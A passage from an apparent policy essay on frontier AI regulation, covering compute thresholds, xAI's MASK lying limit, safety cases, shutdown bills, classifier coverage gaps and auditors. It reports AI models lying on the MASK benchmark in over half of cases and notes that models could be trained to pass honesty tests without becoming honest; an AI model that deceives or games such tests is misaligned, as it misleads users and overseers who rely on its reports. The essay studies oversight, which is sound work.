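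Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained or begun training even one model above the threshold. However, several of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models. The company's framework has to cover those models, and the company must publish a report only when it releases one. For smaller models, SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents. Anthropic's own risk reports cover all its models, so its voluntary policy is broader than the law on this point.

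The gap will grow if training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A company that needs 6 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 2 × 10²⁵ next year and about 7 × 10²⁴ the year after. By then, a model of the same ability would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although the Commission can extend the rules to individual smaller models.

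New York's original bill was even narrower. It covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It would have excluded an equally dangerous model that cost less to train. The final version uses California's definition.

The federal order avoids this problem by testing what models can do, but its tests are secret and cover only hacking. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definition, and repeat the review every year. The department could recommend keeping the compute threshold as an early warning and also covering models that do well on published tests of dangerous abilities. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers to question first, as long as nobody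 assumes that models below it are safe.

### xAI's limit on lying

Elon Musk's company xAI wrote a numerical rule about model behaviour. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their beliefs when given a reason to lie.

A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control is arguably a greater danger with a model that carries out tasks by itself. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this figure an "honesty rate" but also places it just below the limit, which makes sense only if 49% is the share of lies.

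If so, the model passed by one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a model that scores 49% could easily have a true rate of 51%. The limit was also very lenient, because it allowed a model to lie in nearly half of the tests. A developer would need an argument for why 50% is safe enough, just as SMIRK's developers needed one for 93%.

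Even so, this crude rule was easier to check than a safety case. Anyone who knew the two numbers could see that 71.9 was over the limit of 50, without access to the model or weeks of study. The rule failed because xAI both wrote it and decided which models it covered. A regulator could have applied the same limit to every model and refused the exception for coding.

A legal limit would have the same weakness as published driving tests, though. Companies could train their models to pass MASK without making them more honest in ordinary use.

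### Whether approval should depend on an argument

Some advocates want governments to require a safety case for each frontier model now, while the science behind them is still immature. They expect the requirement to advance the science, because a company that can't release a model without good evidence will pay for the research. They point to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators also set requirements before the methods for meeting them were mature.

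Sizewell B supports the view that demanding safety cases can advance the science. Nuclear Electric probably would not have accepted 250 person-years of checking if the inspectors had been unable to stop it from loading fuel into the reactor. The demand achieved less with the Boeing 787, where the Federal Aviation Administration asked for evidence about the battery but accepted a single, unrealistic nail test. Companies have little reason to offer more than the cheapest evidence their reviewers will accept. Demanding safety cases therefore advances the science only if reviewers sometimes refuse approval, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone the power to do so.

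Governments can also fund the science directly, as the US government did with the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments. Every developer can then use the results.

A stricter position is that regulators should withhold approval whenever nobody can make a sound argument, even if this stops the most capable models altogether. How strict this is depends on how much risk the regulator will accept. A regulator who shared Greenblatt's doubts and insisted on his 0.25% limit would expect to refuse approval. Many people would find his more feasible limit, a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, far too high.

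Withholding approval would then pause release until the evidence improves. Supporters of such a pause can fairly say that a developer who cannot explain why a model is safe has no right to release it. But refusing a frontier model would cost its developer far more than Oklo lost when its 1.5-megawatt reactor was refused, so the regulator would face much greater pressure to give in. A ban that covered only release could also let the company use the model internally, where some of the worst accidents might begin.

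Others would start with basic measures that a government can check without judging a whole argument. One bipartisan bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Like closing the pavement under the window crawler, a shutdown works without anyone knowing in advance how the model will fail. It doesn't stop copies that people have downloaded or stolen, and it comes too late if the harm happens before anyone notices.

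Another basic rule would require companies to run their safeguards on every channel through which people use a model, and to check this regularly. Anthropic's safety argument had assumed this coverage, but its classifiers missed contractors' conversations for almost a year. An inspector with a list of channels might have found the gap without knowing anything about biological weapons. Complying with the rule wouldn't show that the classifiers were good enough where they did run, so the developer would still have to argue for that.

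These measures can therefore come first without replacing the safety argument. Their burden is small compared with the harm a mistaken approval could do, and officials could enforce them while still learning to judge safety cases. The main danger is that once companies comply with a short list of measures, legislators may decide they have dealt with the problem.

### Turning good arguments into standards

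If one developer makes a convincing argument, a regulator could require the others to meet the same standard, though opinions differ on whether this is wise. According to Gallagher's summary, the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength. AEI similarly calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

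Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write the technical standards but doesn't want to leave them to the companies. She proposes a system like that of American accounting, in which an expert non-profit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. She also mentions a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Such markets would keep the goal-based approach but give developers less control over the methods.

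New York may try something similar. One bill in the New York State Senate would require the new state office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028. A second would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year to report whether it had followed its framework and where the framework was too vague to check. Gallagher thinks audits do little good if the standards lack substance, since an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework. The two bills would therefore work better together than either would alone.

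Ball's concern about speed applies most strongly to standards that fix a test or a score. The main argument of the 2024 hacking template, that a model can't help a beginner much, no longer works for the leading models. If a government had adopted the template as law, developers might have spent two years improving a document that had lost its purpose. A standard about the quality of evidence would stay useful for longer. For example, METR's complaints about Anthropic's staff survey could become rules that would make sense whatever the next model could do: any such survey must use neutral wording, offer answers below 1% and treat reassuring and worrying replies alike.

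Britain's nuclear regulator took this route after Sizewell B, when it specified how developers must argue that their software is safe but left the design to them. However, it could already learn from one completed review that had taken years of work. No public regulator has yet reviewed a frontier AI safety case in comparable depth, so AI standards would have to draw mostly on companies' own reports and on outside reviews like METR's.

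### Who would check the arguments

Leveson doubted that regulators would have the expertise to judge safety cases, and that doubt applies here too. California sends its reports to an emergency agency, and New York has put its new office in a department that regulates banks and insurers. New York would at least charge developers for the office's costs, according to BillTrack50, so taxpayers need not fund all of it.

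The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the depth of the review. METR took 52 days to review one section of Anthropic's February report. If the leading companies together released 20 models a year, and each model needed five reviewers for 52 days, the work would occupy roughly 14 people all year. Any of these governments could afford that many, if it could recruit them. If each model needed as much checking as the software at Sizewell B, they would require about 5,000 people. A realistic number is probably somewhere in between, but even a few hundred qualified people would be hard to find outside the companies.

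The reviewers also need time. The federal order offers access for at most 30 days before a model goes to other partners, which is less than METR needed for a single section. A government could read the safety argument while the company was still training the model, as Feakins and colleagues would prefer, but the most important test results would still arrive near the end.

Finally, expert reviewers are no use without access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has long tested American models, but *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models first. If the American review takes up the weeks before a release, the British one may come too late to influence the release.

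The companies may soon hire some of the reviewers themselves. On 3 December 2026, the White House published deadlines it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

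On this timetable, the auditors could start work a month before the standards exist, and the companies they audit will write those standards. An auditor who hopes to keep a client also has a reason to approve its work. The Victorian insurance engineers who inspected boilers depended on their customers too, but their employers had to pay when a boiler exploded. The published deadlines include no similar requirement for AI auditors to pay for their mistakes.
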